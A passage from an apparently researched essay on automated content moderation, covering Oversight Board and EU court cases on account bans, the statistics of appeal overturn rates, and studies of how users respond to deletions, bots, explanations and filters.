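Nobody outside Meta knows how common such cases are. A petition about the bans had more than 34,000 signatures in 2025 and more than 60,000 by July 2026, but signing a petition doesn't prove that Meta banned anyone wrongly, and reporters choose sympathetic people to write about. Some of those who complain probably did break a rule, but they still need to know which one, if only to avoid breaking it again.

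### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review some of its decisions about content. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was its first decision about the permanent closure of an account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third used a sexual slur against her. The Board agreed that Meta was right to close the account.

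The Board was much less satisfied with how Meta had reached that outcome. Meta hadn't promptly reviewed either threat. It acted only after the journalist complained to people she knew at the company, and then only on the second attempt. The Board pointed out that a victim without such contacts would have had no recourse. The delay was also bad for the account holder, who might have learned from earlier penalties.

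The rules were hard to understand even for users who looked them up. Meta said on one page that a user might be unable to post for 30 days after five strikes (recorded violations), and on another that this penalty took ten. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts. Its only step before closing an account is to block live broadcasting, a feature open only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had done this to the account ten times, with no apparent effect. The Oversight Board suggested that temporarily stopping someone from posting would be a more sensible penalty for bad posts.

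More than 750 people sent in comments that met the Board's terms. Many didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or couldn't appeal, and some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called this evidence anecdotal, which is fair, but used it to set out general principles for platforms. It said companies should tell users which rule they broke, the penalty, how to appeal and what part automation played, and should keep this information available to people who can no longer log in. It also said an appeal should let users give their reasons in writing.

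The Board wrote that an appeal isn't effective if it runs a decision "through the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". Suppose a model has wrongly banned 1,000 people. An independent reviewer who misjudges one case in ten would leave 100 of them banned, whereas the same model, given the same information, would leave nearly all of them banned. A different model would do better, since equally accurate models often disagree about borderline posts. Neither model can take into account that a post was a joke between friends unless Ruth is allowed to explain it.

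The decision is a weak check on wrongful bans. Meta chose a case in which the ban was justified. The Board heard from Meta and the journalist but received no statement from the account holder, because the case didn't start with a user's appeal. The Board's charter doesn't let it take appeals from people who have lost their accounts. Since the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, though it expects to make some in later account cases. According to *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026), Meta welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld the ban.

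### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union rights that Ault, in Toronto, does not have. It covers nearly everything on Ruth's list, and has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 14 | Explain in plain language what it restricts and how, including its use of algorithms and human review, and apply the rules diligently, objectively and proportionately |
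| 17 | Give anyone it sanctions a clear and specific statement of reasons |
| 20 | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, reverse unjustified decisions promptly and give reasons for its answer |
| 21 | Cooperate in good faith with an independent dispute body, certified by a national regulator, if the user takes the case to one |

The statement of reasons under Article 17 must include the penalty and how long it lasts, the facts behind it, and whether the company used automation. It must also give the law or contract term the company relied on, the reason the content broke it, and the ways to challenge the decision. There are exceptions, notably for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

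Article 20 limits the automation of appeals. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and a platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means. This clearly rules out a system in which a model rejects complaints and nobody looks at them. It is less clear whether it allows an employee to approve a model's rejections a hundred at a time, although that would be hard to reconcile with the duty to handle complaints diligently.

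Hanson ran her business from Portugal, so these rules should have protected her. Meta may refuse a second internal review, but Article 20 requires it to tell people about the independent dispute bodies. If the two sentences Constantin quotes were Meta's whole answer, Meta broke this rule.

A dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, and using one costs the user little or nothing, but its decisions don't bind the platform. In Bovens's terms, Article 21 supplies a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement but has little power to impose consequences, which have to come from courts and regulators. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from 14 and 17. This seems reasonable, since a site with three employees can explain a ban more easily than it can run an appeals system.

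Giving reasons at this scale is expensive. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, accepts this and adds that explanations could, in theory, help spammers and criminals get around the rules. He doesn't consider either problem urgent, because the major platforms seem to explain far too little. All but small platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, which has collected billions of them. The entries record whether the platform used automation but not how an appeal ended, so the database is much better for counting decisions than for finding wrong ones.

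### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

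Companies don't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. A platform may therefore still fall under Article 22 if a moderator bans everyone whose comments score above 0.9. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead.

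### Mekić v. X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, tested both laws against X (formerly Twitter), where he had a paid account. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's software flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation and hid his account and posts from searches.

X didn't tell him that it had restricted his account, and he learned of it from other users who couldn't find the account. He wrote to X on 13 October and got a standard reply saying that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. He got a specific explanation only in January 2024, in a letter from X's lawyer, after he had gone to court.

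Mekić represented himself in two cases. On 5 July 2024, in the case under the Digital Services Act, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that X had broken Article 17 because none of its messages contained the required information. X argued that it couldn't be expected to send such notices, given the number of posts on its platform. The judge answered that X's size did not excuse it, and that large platforms have greater obligations under the law.

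X also relied on its terms of service, which let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The judge held that these terms were unfair to consumers and that X had broken its contract, and awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for, the price of his subscription for the days it hadn't worked properly. The court also found that X had no proper point of contact. Under Article 12 of the Act, users must be able to choose a way of getting in touch that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, so a European in Ault's position could object to being offered only chatbots. X had two weeks to provide a contact point or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

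Strictly speaking, the court awarded the $1.87 for breach of contract, although Leerssen describes it as the first award of damages under the Digital Services Act. The court refused to issue a formal declaration about Article 17 because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had shown no further harm. It is therefore still unsettled whether someone can get money simply because a platform failed to explain itself.

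The other judgment, which the Amsterdam District Court (2024) gave a day earlier, concerned the GDPR. X argued that its decision wasn't automated, because people had set the parameters of the detection system. The court disagreed because, in its view, human intervention requires a person who assesses the restriction itself, has the authority to change it and considers all the relevant information.

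That is a demanding definition and, I think rightly, it excludes the engineer who picks a threshold months in advance.

 It would arguably also exclude Discord's staff, whose decisions to clear thousands of banned accounts had no effect.

The court held that the restriction was serious enough for Article 22 to apply, because Mekić used his account professionally and an association with child abuse could have had grave consequences for him. The judge didn't blame X for restricting the account while it investigated, but found that X should have told Mekić at once what it had done and what might follow, instead of saying nothing. The court ordered X to give him the information, including his entries in Guano, its internal log of actions on an account, or pay €4,000 a day.

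X handed over the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets, and appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026) dates the appeal ruling to 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the appeal judges read the full notes and reviewed each redaction. They let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use those times to learn how fast X's systems respond. For most of the other redactions, the judges wanted X to show a concrete risk that people would evade its systems, but X had described only a general one.

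This seems a good way to handle secrecy, because a judge can check a company's claim without publishing the secret. It is also slow, since the dispute over a five-day restriction went on for two and a half years. Mekić knew the law well enough to argue his own case, and other users could confirm his penalty by searching for his name. Leerssen points out that a platform can also show someone's posts in fewer people's feeds, which is much harder to prove.

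A Belgian court made a larger award, ordering Meta to pay Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, about €27,000 over hidden restrictions on his account. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that Meta had failed to tell him that it was making automated decisions, how they worked and what their consequences would be.

### Why overturn rates mislead

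Platforms and dispute bodies often publish the share of appeals that succeed. This overturn rate can differ greatly from the share of decisions that were wrong.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are mistakes, a true error rate of 10%. People whose posts broke the rules mostly know it, so only 1% of them appeal, compared with 10% of people whose posts were removed by mistake. That makes 90 appeals against correct removals and 100 against mistaken ones. If the reviewers decide every case correctly, 100 of the 190 appeals succeed, an overturn rate of 53%.

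Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in 10,000 decisions, an error rate of 10%. It reverses 100 of these removals on appeal, and the other 900 people never appeal. If more than half of all appeals succeed, a critic could claim that the platform is wrong more than half the time, which exaggerates its errors about fivefold. The platform could reply that it reversed only 1% of its decisions, which understates them tenfold. Neither figure counts the 900 errors that went unappealed.

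More generally, if e is the error rate, a the share of wrongly sanctioned people who appeal, and b the share of rightly sanctioned people who do, then with perfect reviewers

overturn rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

The platform can change the overturn rate without making better decisions. If it hides the appeal button so well that only 2% of wrongly sanctioned users find it, and the guilty appeal as often as before, 20 of 110 appeals succeed and the rate falls to 18%. A system that rejects every appeal within minutes would have an overturn rate of zero.

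The same caution applies to Europe's dispute bodies. According to the European Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 75% of the cases they closed. That figure is good evidence that the bodies are worth using, but we can't reliably infer from it how often the platforms are wrong. People who take a dispute that far are probably unusually confident that they're right. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, also decides for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content, so some decisions were overturned because the platform didn't respond, rather than because it had misjudged the post.

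A random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If independent reviewers checked 500 of the 10,000 removals, chosen at random, they would find about 50 mistakes and could estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take about three percentage points. The sample would include people who never appealed, and a platform could also sample each language separately.

### Who should review the appeals

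A group of advocacy organisations and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles, the best-known standard outside the law. They published the first version in 2018, although EFF dates it to 2020, and a revised version followed in 2021. The first version asked companies to publish figures on their removals, notify the people affected and offer an appeal in which someone who had no part in the original decision considers new information and explains the result. The revised version adds that companies should use automation to remove content or suspend accounts only when they have good reason to trust its accuracy, whether or not a person also reviews the decision.

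Writing for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) build on these principles with eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. They want companies to use automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them, to say when they use it, and to audit their own and their suppliers' systems for bias. Companies should regularly publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. Users should be able to appeal and add context, and human moderators should decide the appeals promptly. The last two recommendations are for lawmakers, who should not force platforms to automate moderation or dictate designs that favour particular kinds of speech.

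An objection is that human review of every appeal doesn't scale. If a platform receives 500,000 appeals a day and a careful review takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take almost 42,000 hours, or about 5,200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Under that pressure, reviewers would soon spend 30 seconds on each appeal instead of five minutes, and their review adds little if they hurriedly approve whatever the software decided.

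The Oversight Board asks for less. It accepts automation in appeals but wants companies to prioritize human review of borderline cases, especially where a single violation can close an account. This looks more realistic. If 2% of the 500,000 appeals concerned closed accounts, about 100 reviewers a day could spend five minutes on each of those. But software would presumably select the borderline cases, and a model that misclassified Ruth's joke with high confidence wouldn't select hers. Sending every permanent ban to a human reviewer avoids this problem.

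Another approach is to reduce the number of appeals that people have to read. Shubham Atreja, Jane Im and colleagues (2023) designed AppealMod together with volunteer Reddit moderators. These moderators were spending a lot of effort on appeals from people they had banned. When a banned user appeals, AppealMod requests more information before a moderator sees the case. The designers expected people who only wanted to insult the moderators to give up, and people with a serious case to respond.

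AppealMod was tested for four months in a community of more than 29 million users, with appeals assigned at random to it or to the usual process. Moderators had to look at only 30% of the appeals that went through AppealMod, and at fewer than 10% of those with toxic wording. They still granted about as many appeals as under the usual process.

This is encouraging because the software only collects the context that a reviewer needs, and a person decides every appeal. But granting the same number of appeals doesn't prove that the same kinds of people won them. Someone who writes poorly in the community's language, or who is too upset to fill in another form, may give up despite having a good case. The test also covered only bans in one community with committed moderators, and conditions at Meta are very different.

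A system like AppealMod would also raise the overturn rate. If its questions led 60 of the 90 rightly sanctioned people in the earlier example to drop their appeals, but none of the 100 wrongly sanctioned people, the rate would rise from 53% to 77% even though the platform made as many mistakes as before.

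## How people respond to being policed by software

Few people appeal when software deletes something they wrote. Of those who don't, some behave better afterwards, but others may leave or look for wording that gets past the filter. A platform that counts only its correct deletions can't tell how people have reacted.

### Deleted comments on Facebook

The best evidence that automated deletion improves behaviour comes from Facebook. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) analysed 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. They looked at how Facebook enforced its policy against violence and incitement.

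Facebook used a classifier to score each comment and set two thresholds. It hid comments that scored between the two, so people saw them only if they changed a setting to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above the higher threshold and warned the people who had posted them. Other users saw no sign of the deleted comments.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing Facebook comments that scored just above a threshold with those that scored just below it, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues did with flagged edits on Wikipedia. Comparing people whose comments were deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because someone who has threatened one person is probably more likely to threaten another. On Facebook, the design had to be "fuzzy" because the threshold didn't decide every case. Facebook sometimes deleted lower-scoring comments that users had reported,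 and other systems exempted some higher-scoring ones.

The researchers corrected for this with a division. Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of the comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it. Over the next week, the authors just above the threshold break the rules 0.06 times less on average than those just below. The threshold changed the outcome for only half of the comments (70% minus 20%), so that half must account for the whole difference. The effect of one deletion is therefore

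0.06 / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.12 fewer violations

The actual result was almost the same. Among people with no recent violations, a deletion led to about 0.12 fewer violations in the following week. People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations. Each row of the table gives the effect as a running total since the deletion, and the later rows cover fewer people.

| Days since the deletion | Change in comments and posts written | Change in violations |
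|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |

People seem to have posted less for a week or two after a deletion, then caught up in total posts but not in violations. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. More than half of the reduction in violations came in the first week, though, so the effect lasted mainly in that people didn't make up for it later. Deletion also reduced violations among people who had already broken the rules recently, but those estimates are less precise, and Facebook also stopped these people from posting for a day.

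Deleting a comment also affected other people in the same thread. Among threads with up to 20 comments at the time, those where the comment fell just below the threshold for deletion had about 1.5 later violations, and deletion reduced that number by about 0.95. The drop was nearly as large when later comments by the person whose comment was deleted were excluded. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads.

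Those shorter threads also received about 13 fewer comments after a deletion, compared with an average of 28 just below the threshold. At the usual rate of violations per comment, that alone would account for about 0.7 fewer violations, or three quarters of the drop. Deletion may therefore have reduced violations more by cutting arguments short than by making them politer.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone's later behaviour. One possible reason is that the hidden comments had lower scores and were probably milder. Another is that people may not have known their comments were hidden, and so had no reason to change, since the study mentions a warning only for deletions. Hiding may still have protected readers, which the study didn't measure. The study may also underestimate the effect of deletion, because it compared deleted comments with others, most of which Facebook had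 already hidden.

The results cover one policy, in one country and one language, and only comments near the thresholds, so the effects might differ for blatant threats. Justin Cheng, one of the three authors, worked at Meta. I think a bigger problem is that the study counts a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a comment. Someone who learned to threaten people in words that the classifier missed would appear to have stopped. The study also doesn't separate correct deletions from mistaken ones, so it can't show how people react when software wrongly deletes a joke.

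### Newcomers on Wikipedia

After a warning, a long-time Facebook user has a reason to come back because their friends are there, whereas a new Wikipedia editor can leave without losing anything.

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) attributes the decline partly to how the site rejected newcomers' work. Raters looked at the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year, without seeing the dates, and judged whether each person was trying to help. They judged that about 80% of the newcomers from 2006 on were trying to help.

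Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these good-faith newcomers who had an edit reversed in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

The figures give only weak support to the idea that bots drove newcomers away. Suppose that every newcomer whose edit was reversed left at once. In early 2006, the remaining 93.9% would then have stayed at a rate of 27.3%. If the 81.8% whose edits were not reversed a year later had stayed at the same rate, 22.3% of all good-faith newcomers would have remained. The extra reversals can therefore explain at most about 3 points of the 14-percentage-point fall in retention, unless they also discouraged people whose own edits survived. The samples were also small, with the two retention rates corresponding to about 20 people and nine people.

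Automated tools are also unlikely to be the main cause, because they became common only after the steepest fall. They accounted for none of the reversals of good-faith newcomers' edits in 2006 and 40% in 2010. Most tool-based rejections of newcomers came from people using programs such as Huggle, not from bots.

Halfaker and colleagues found that good-faith newcomers were less likely to stay when a tool was involved in reversing their edits. But the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost total.

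The evidence about conversations is more convincing. By custom, an editor who disagrees with a reversal raises it on the article's talk page, and the person who made the reversal replies. When newcomers did this in 2010, editors who had reversed the edit by hand replied 56% of the time. Users of Twinkle, a browser extension, replied at about the same rate, but Huggle users replied 7% of the time. None of the major bots could reply, yet 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had reversed their edits.

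A later study suggests that communities can lose newcomers without much automation. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill's *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* repeated much of an earlier analysis of Wikipedia on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia. The average wiki grew and then shrank, as Wikipedia had. As it aged, its editors also rejected more newcomers' work and fewer newcomers stayed, although tool-based rejection was extremely rare. The arrival of Facebook and smartphones is an unlikely explanation because the wikis went through this in different years, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018).

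Automated tools probably made Wikipedia's hostile welcome to newcomers faster and more impersonal, but the hostility seems to have had another cause. *ORES* (2019), a paper about Wikipedia's scoring system of that name, says that the community had prioritized removing vandalism efficiently far above newcomers' experience, and that its quality control had hardly changed in a decade.

Newcomers to Wikipedia are slightly more likely to edit after a person replies to their question. English Wikipedia now assigns every new account a volunteer mentor, and Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, studied 34,073 newcomers who asked their mentor a question. About a quarter of the questions never got an answer. Of the newcomers who got a reply, 22% edited an article in the next two weeks, compared with an estimated 20% if they had not got one. The difference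 was larger, at 3.4 percentage points, for questions about rules and norms.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, although Wikipedia assigns mentors at random and the researchers adjusted for 164 characteristics of the newcomers and their questions. The average effect was about half as large when they measured both groups from the same moment. Still, newcomers who ask about a rule seem to benefit from an answer, and Huggle users usually didn't give one.

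### Rebukes from bots that pass as people

Software can also enforce a norm by rebuking people who break it. In a Twitter experiment described in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2017) used accounts he controlled to rebuke white men who had used an anti-black slur while harassing other users. Each man got the same message reminding him that such language hurts real people, according to Munger's own account, reposted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *How a Twitter-bot can stop harassment*.

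Each account appeared to belong to a white or black man and had either many followers or few. Only rebukes from the white man with many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur. The effect lasted about one of the two months that Munger tracked.

Munger called the accounts bots, but the men had every reason to think a person was talking to them, so the experiment is mostly evidence about how people respond to other people. It fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people care what others in their group think they should do. When a seemingly popular white man rebuked them, the subjects believed that someone like them disapproved. An ordinary filter can't have this effect, because nobody regards it as a member of the group. A platform could imitate Munger's method only by deceiving its users, who would probably stop taking rebukes from strangers seriously once they found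 out.

Later experiments give conflicting evidence about what such a message should contain. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) replied to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Appeals to empathy led people to delete more of their old posts and to write slightly fewer new ones over four weeks, while humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

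In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel ran a field experiment with 2,664 users who had posted hateful content. They compared generic, prewritten replies with replies that a language model had tailored to the hateful post. A generic warning about consequences reduced hate speech. The tailored replies didn't, and may have made things worse.

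*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) is more favourable to tailoring replies to the user, the conversation and the community's norms. But it measured how good people thought the replies were, while the field experiment measured what hateful users did next. A reply that impresses onlookers may only annoy the person who receives it. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), a study of Reddit, gives an example of a reply that drew a hateful commenter back into the conversation to post another hateful comment.

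The models in the 2024 experiment are now old, and better ones might write more effective replies. So far, though, the evidence is stronger for a short, generic warning than for a clever argument.

### Who people trust to decide

People may accept an unwelcome decision if they think whoever made it had the right to do so. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 93 American Facebook users to find out whom they regard as legitimate decision-makers. Each user saw four posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The survey attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers had chosen the outcomes at random, so no process made better decisions than another.

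Participants rated each process on trust, fairness and three similar qualities, which gave a score with a 20-point range. They rated the expert panel 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 points above the jury. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more than whether experts or algorithms made it. The gap between participants who strongly agreed with an outcome and those who strongly disagreed was about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms.

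About half of the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four processes, mostly because it has no agenda. But a third named it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it couldn't understand human language well enough. Some participants trusted it only if people checked its decisions or heard appeals.

The survey was small, and people may trust algorithms more or less now that language models have improved so much. The researchers also deliberately picked posts that people disagreed about, which probably exaggerates how much the outcome matters. On the other hand, the participants were judging strangers' posts, and someone who has lost an account would presumably care even more about the outcome.

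Popularity is a poor test of a moderation system because users may approve of software that deletes what most of them dislike, even if it treats everyone else badly. Replacing an algorithm with a more respectable body also has limited benefit for a platform. A panel of experts that upholds a wrongful ban will probably not seem very legitimate to the person banned.

### Explanations from software and from other players

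In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts to see what happened after moderators removed a post. People who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators.

The study was observational, so some of the difference may have come from the kinds of communities that explain removals. But a person who learns which rule a post broke is plausibly less likely to break it again. Many removals concern rules that people don't know about, such as a required format for titles, and a bot can explain those well. An explanation of why a joke counted as an insult is harder to write in advance.

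People can see a process as fair because of features that don't make it fairer. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 Americans report a post through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Those who saw the community guidelines considered the process more transparent, and those who got a text box felt they had more of a voice.

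The participants felt heard even though the forms were simulations and nobody had acted on what they typed. A platform could therefore make users feel heard by adding a text box that nobody reads. Its survey results would improve, at least until users noticed that their reports had no effect, but the platform would be no more accountable.

When a platform's explanation is missing or unhelpful, people ask one another. Yubo Kou and Xinning Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied players of an online game who discussed automated punishments. A player might insist that the system had punished them for nothing, and others would work out the probable cause from the community's norms and their experience of the game, which the system's notices didn't contain.

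In effect, the players were bringing back the discussion that normally surrounds a norm, which the automated decision had left out. A fellow player can say "that's how it sounds to the rest of us", which may persuade someone who would ignore a form letter. But the players had no power to reverse a punishment, and because they couldn't inspect the system, a plausible explanation could be wrong. They might therefore have persuaded someone who was punished by mistake to accept the blame.

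### Coded language

Discussions about why a system punished someone also teach people how to avoid punishment. Coded language usually starts when a filter blocks a word and people respell it or replace it with something that sounds or looks similar. Others copy the most successful substitute until it becomes an ordinary word within the group. Eventually moderators notice the substitute and add it to the filter, and the group moves on to another.

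Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied how Instagram users responded when the platform restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Users invented misspelled variants, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the variants attracted more engagement than posts with the original tags had, and their content was more disturbing. The restrictions may have pushed the most committed users into smaller groups, but these users might have become more extreme anyway.

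People with nothing to hide use coded language too. Many write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide", including some who are grieving or asking for help, because they believe a platform will hide posts containing the usual words. They may be wrong. When a platform keeps its filters secret, people have to guess what it blocks, and a cautious person will avoid words that were always allowed.

Substituting words to get past a filter makes a discussion harder to follow, even if the posts stay up. A newcomer or a person from another country may not understand the substitute, and someone searching for help with suicidal thoughts may not find posts that avoid the word "suicide". The filter has this effect without changing anyone's opinion about what is acceptable to discuss.

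Simple respellings and substitutions work less well against a classifier or language model that processes the whole sentence than against a word list, because a substitute such as "unalive" appears in much the same contexts as "kill". But a group can also give an innocent phrase a private meaning, which no model can recognise without some information about how the group uses the phrase.

It is unclear how many people, after a warning from Facebook, switched to wording that its classifier missed. Most of them probably didn't study the classifier after a single deletion, but the researchers could have checked by having people read a random sample of later comments.

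### Whether a penalty can weaken the norm

People who disguise a word usually know that others object to it, so their evasion leaves the norm intact. A penalty could do more lasting harm if it changed what people think they owe one another. The usual evidence for this is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini.

"A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, if they were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed that high after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week. The four centres without a fine saw no similar increase.

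One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine removed that guilt by making lateness look like a service they could buy cheaply. Another is that parents learned from the fine how mild the worst consequence would be. Before, they might have worried that the centre would eventually refuse to look after their child.

Suppose members of a forum avoid insulting each other because they would be ashamed to, and the moderators then install software that deletes insults. Members may start to assume that anything the software lets through is acceptable. They may also learn that the worst consequence of an insult is having to retype a comment.

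But the comparison has limits. A late parent who paid 10 shekels got more time in return, while a person whose comment a platform deletes gets nothing. The fine was also the same every time, whereas platforms usually impose harsher penalties for repeated violations. And when Facebook deleted people's comments, their violations fell by about half in the first week, while lateness in Haifa doubled.

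The Facebook result doesn't rule out displacement, however. Everyone in that study was already using a platform with automated moderation, and the researchers measured only how people reacted to one more deletion. If the system as a whole had weakened people's own sense of what was acceptable, it would have done so on both sides of the threshold, and comparing them would not have shown the effect.

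Wikipedia's volunteers and Reddit's moderators have kept enforcing norms after software took over part of the work. But they chose to enforce rules. Ordinary members, who might once have told a friend that a joke went too far, could behave differently.

A platform could test this by switching off a filter in randomly chosen forums and counting both the insults and how often members object to them. A better test would install the filter in only some forums from the start and compare them with the rest, because removing a filter may not restore the norm that existed before it. In Haifa, abolishing the fine didn't bring the old norm back, at least not in the few weeks that Gneezy and Rustichini kept watching.

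## Arguments for and against automated enforcement

Without an experiment like that, nobody can say how much automated enforcement harms a norm. People who run communities still have to decide whether to use it, and they rely on arguments about what humans can manage and what enforcement is for.

### Too many posts for people to read

The most common argument for delegating enforcement to software is that there is no alternative. A platform has to remove at least some posts, such as scams and threats, but people post far more than any staff could read.

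*The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, from the American think tank AEI, gives the daily volume as 500 million tweets and 720,000 hours of video. Reading each tweet for five seconds would take about 87,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and watching the videos would take another 90,000. Content moderation employs a little over 100,000 people worldwide, according to an industry estimate in *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025).

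But people don't have to review every post. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) quotes a Twitter executive who supposed in 2014 that 99.999% of tweets posed no risk, which left about 150,000 a month that might. At five minutes per tweet, 52 people could review those 5,000 tweets a day. The real workload would be much larger, because any method of finding those tweets also turns up harmless ones. Still, the estimate by Tonneau and colleagues for hateful tweets in English suggests that Twitter could have afforded far more review. The volume of posts is a good reason to let software search for breaches, but a weaker reason to let it impose penalties.

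A more radical reply is that the companies chose this volume. It builds on the work of Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar at Microsoft Research, who describes how growth changed moderation. In early online communities, members knew the webmaster and one another, and could settle hard cases by discussion. Facebook's first moderators were Harvard student volunteers. By 2009, 150 of its 850 employees moderated posts, and as it kept growing it turned to contractors, who often have only seconds to review each complaint and see the post out of context. Gillespie thinks judgements about offence and value should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be, but platforms are now so large that they increasingly need to automate them.

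If platforms need automated enforcement because of their size, that size is itself open to question. Gillespie (2023), in *The Fact of Content Moderation*, argues that researchers need not solve the industry's problems as the industry defines them. The industry assumes, for example, that a single company should oversee what billions of people post. A company could instead enter a country only after hiring enough moderators who speak the language, limit how far a stranger's post can spread, or leave most rules to smaller communities, as Reddit does. After workshops with 33 people who work on moderation, Blackwell similarly concluded that pursuing rapid growth undermines good governance.

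Users benefit from a platform's size, since they join large platforms to find people who are already there. The people who have to cope with growth often had no say in it. A moderator of one Reddit community told researchers that it had grown from 15 million to 20 million members in a month. Volunteers in that position can fairly say that they have no alternative to software. Reddit's owners have less right to say so, because they decide how communities grow and what help moderators get.

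### Sparing people from terrible material

Reviewing posts can harm the people who do it. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, a research group at the University of Massachusetts, reports that contractors for Facebook developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and mentions a moderator who had seen "hundreds of beheadings". If software can recognise such videos, a company that keeps paying people to watch them is harming those people unnecessarily.

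Automation shifts some of this harm to the people who label the examples a classifier learns from and to those who hear appeals. Working conditions also contribute to the harm. Blackwell describes low-paid moderators who review hundreds of items a day and have seconds to decide each one. A company could pay them better and give them fewer items without automating anything.

Even so, software can greatly reduce how often people have to look at disturbing material. If 10,000 accounts upload copies of the same beheading video, one person can confirm what it shows, and matching software can then catch most of the copies.

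This reasoning doesn't apply to every rule. A moderator who reads rude remarks about novels all evening may get tired, but is unlikely to be traumatised. Software can also protect moderators without deciding anything, for example by warning them before they open a gruesome image.

### Programs are easier to test

A program can be easier to test for bias than a person. If a forum wants to know whether a human moderator is harsher on people who write in a particular dialect, it could show him the same comment in two dialects, but he would probably notice the repetition. It can instead give a program 1,000 old comments, change only the dialect, and count how many verdicts change. If the program is biased, the forum can adjust it and run the test again.

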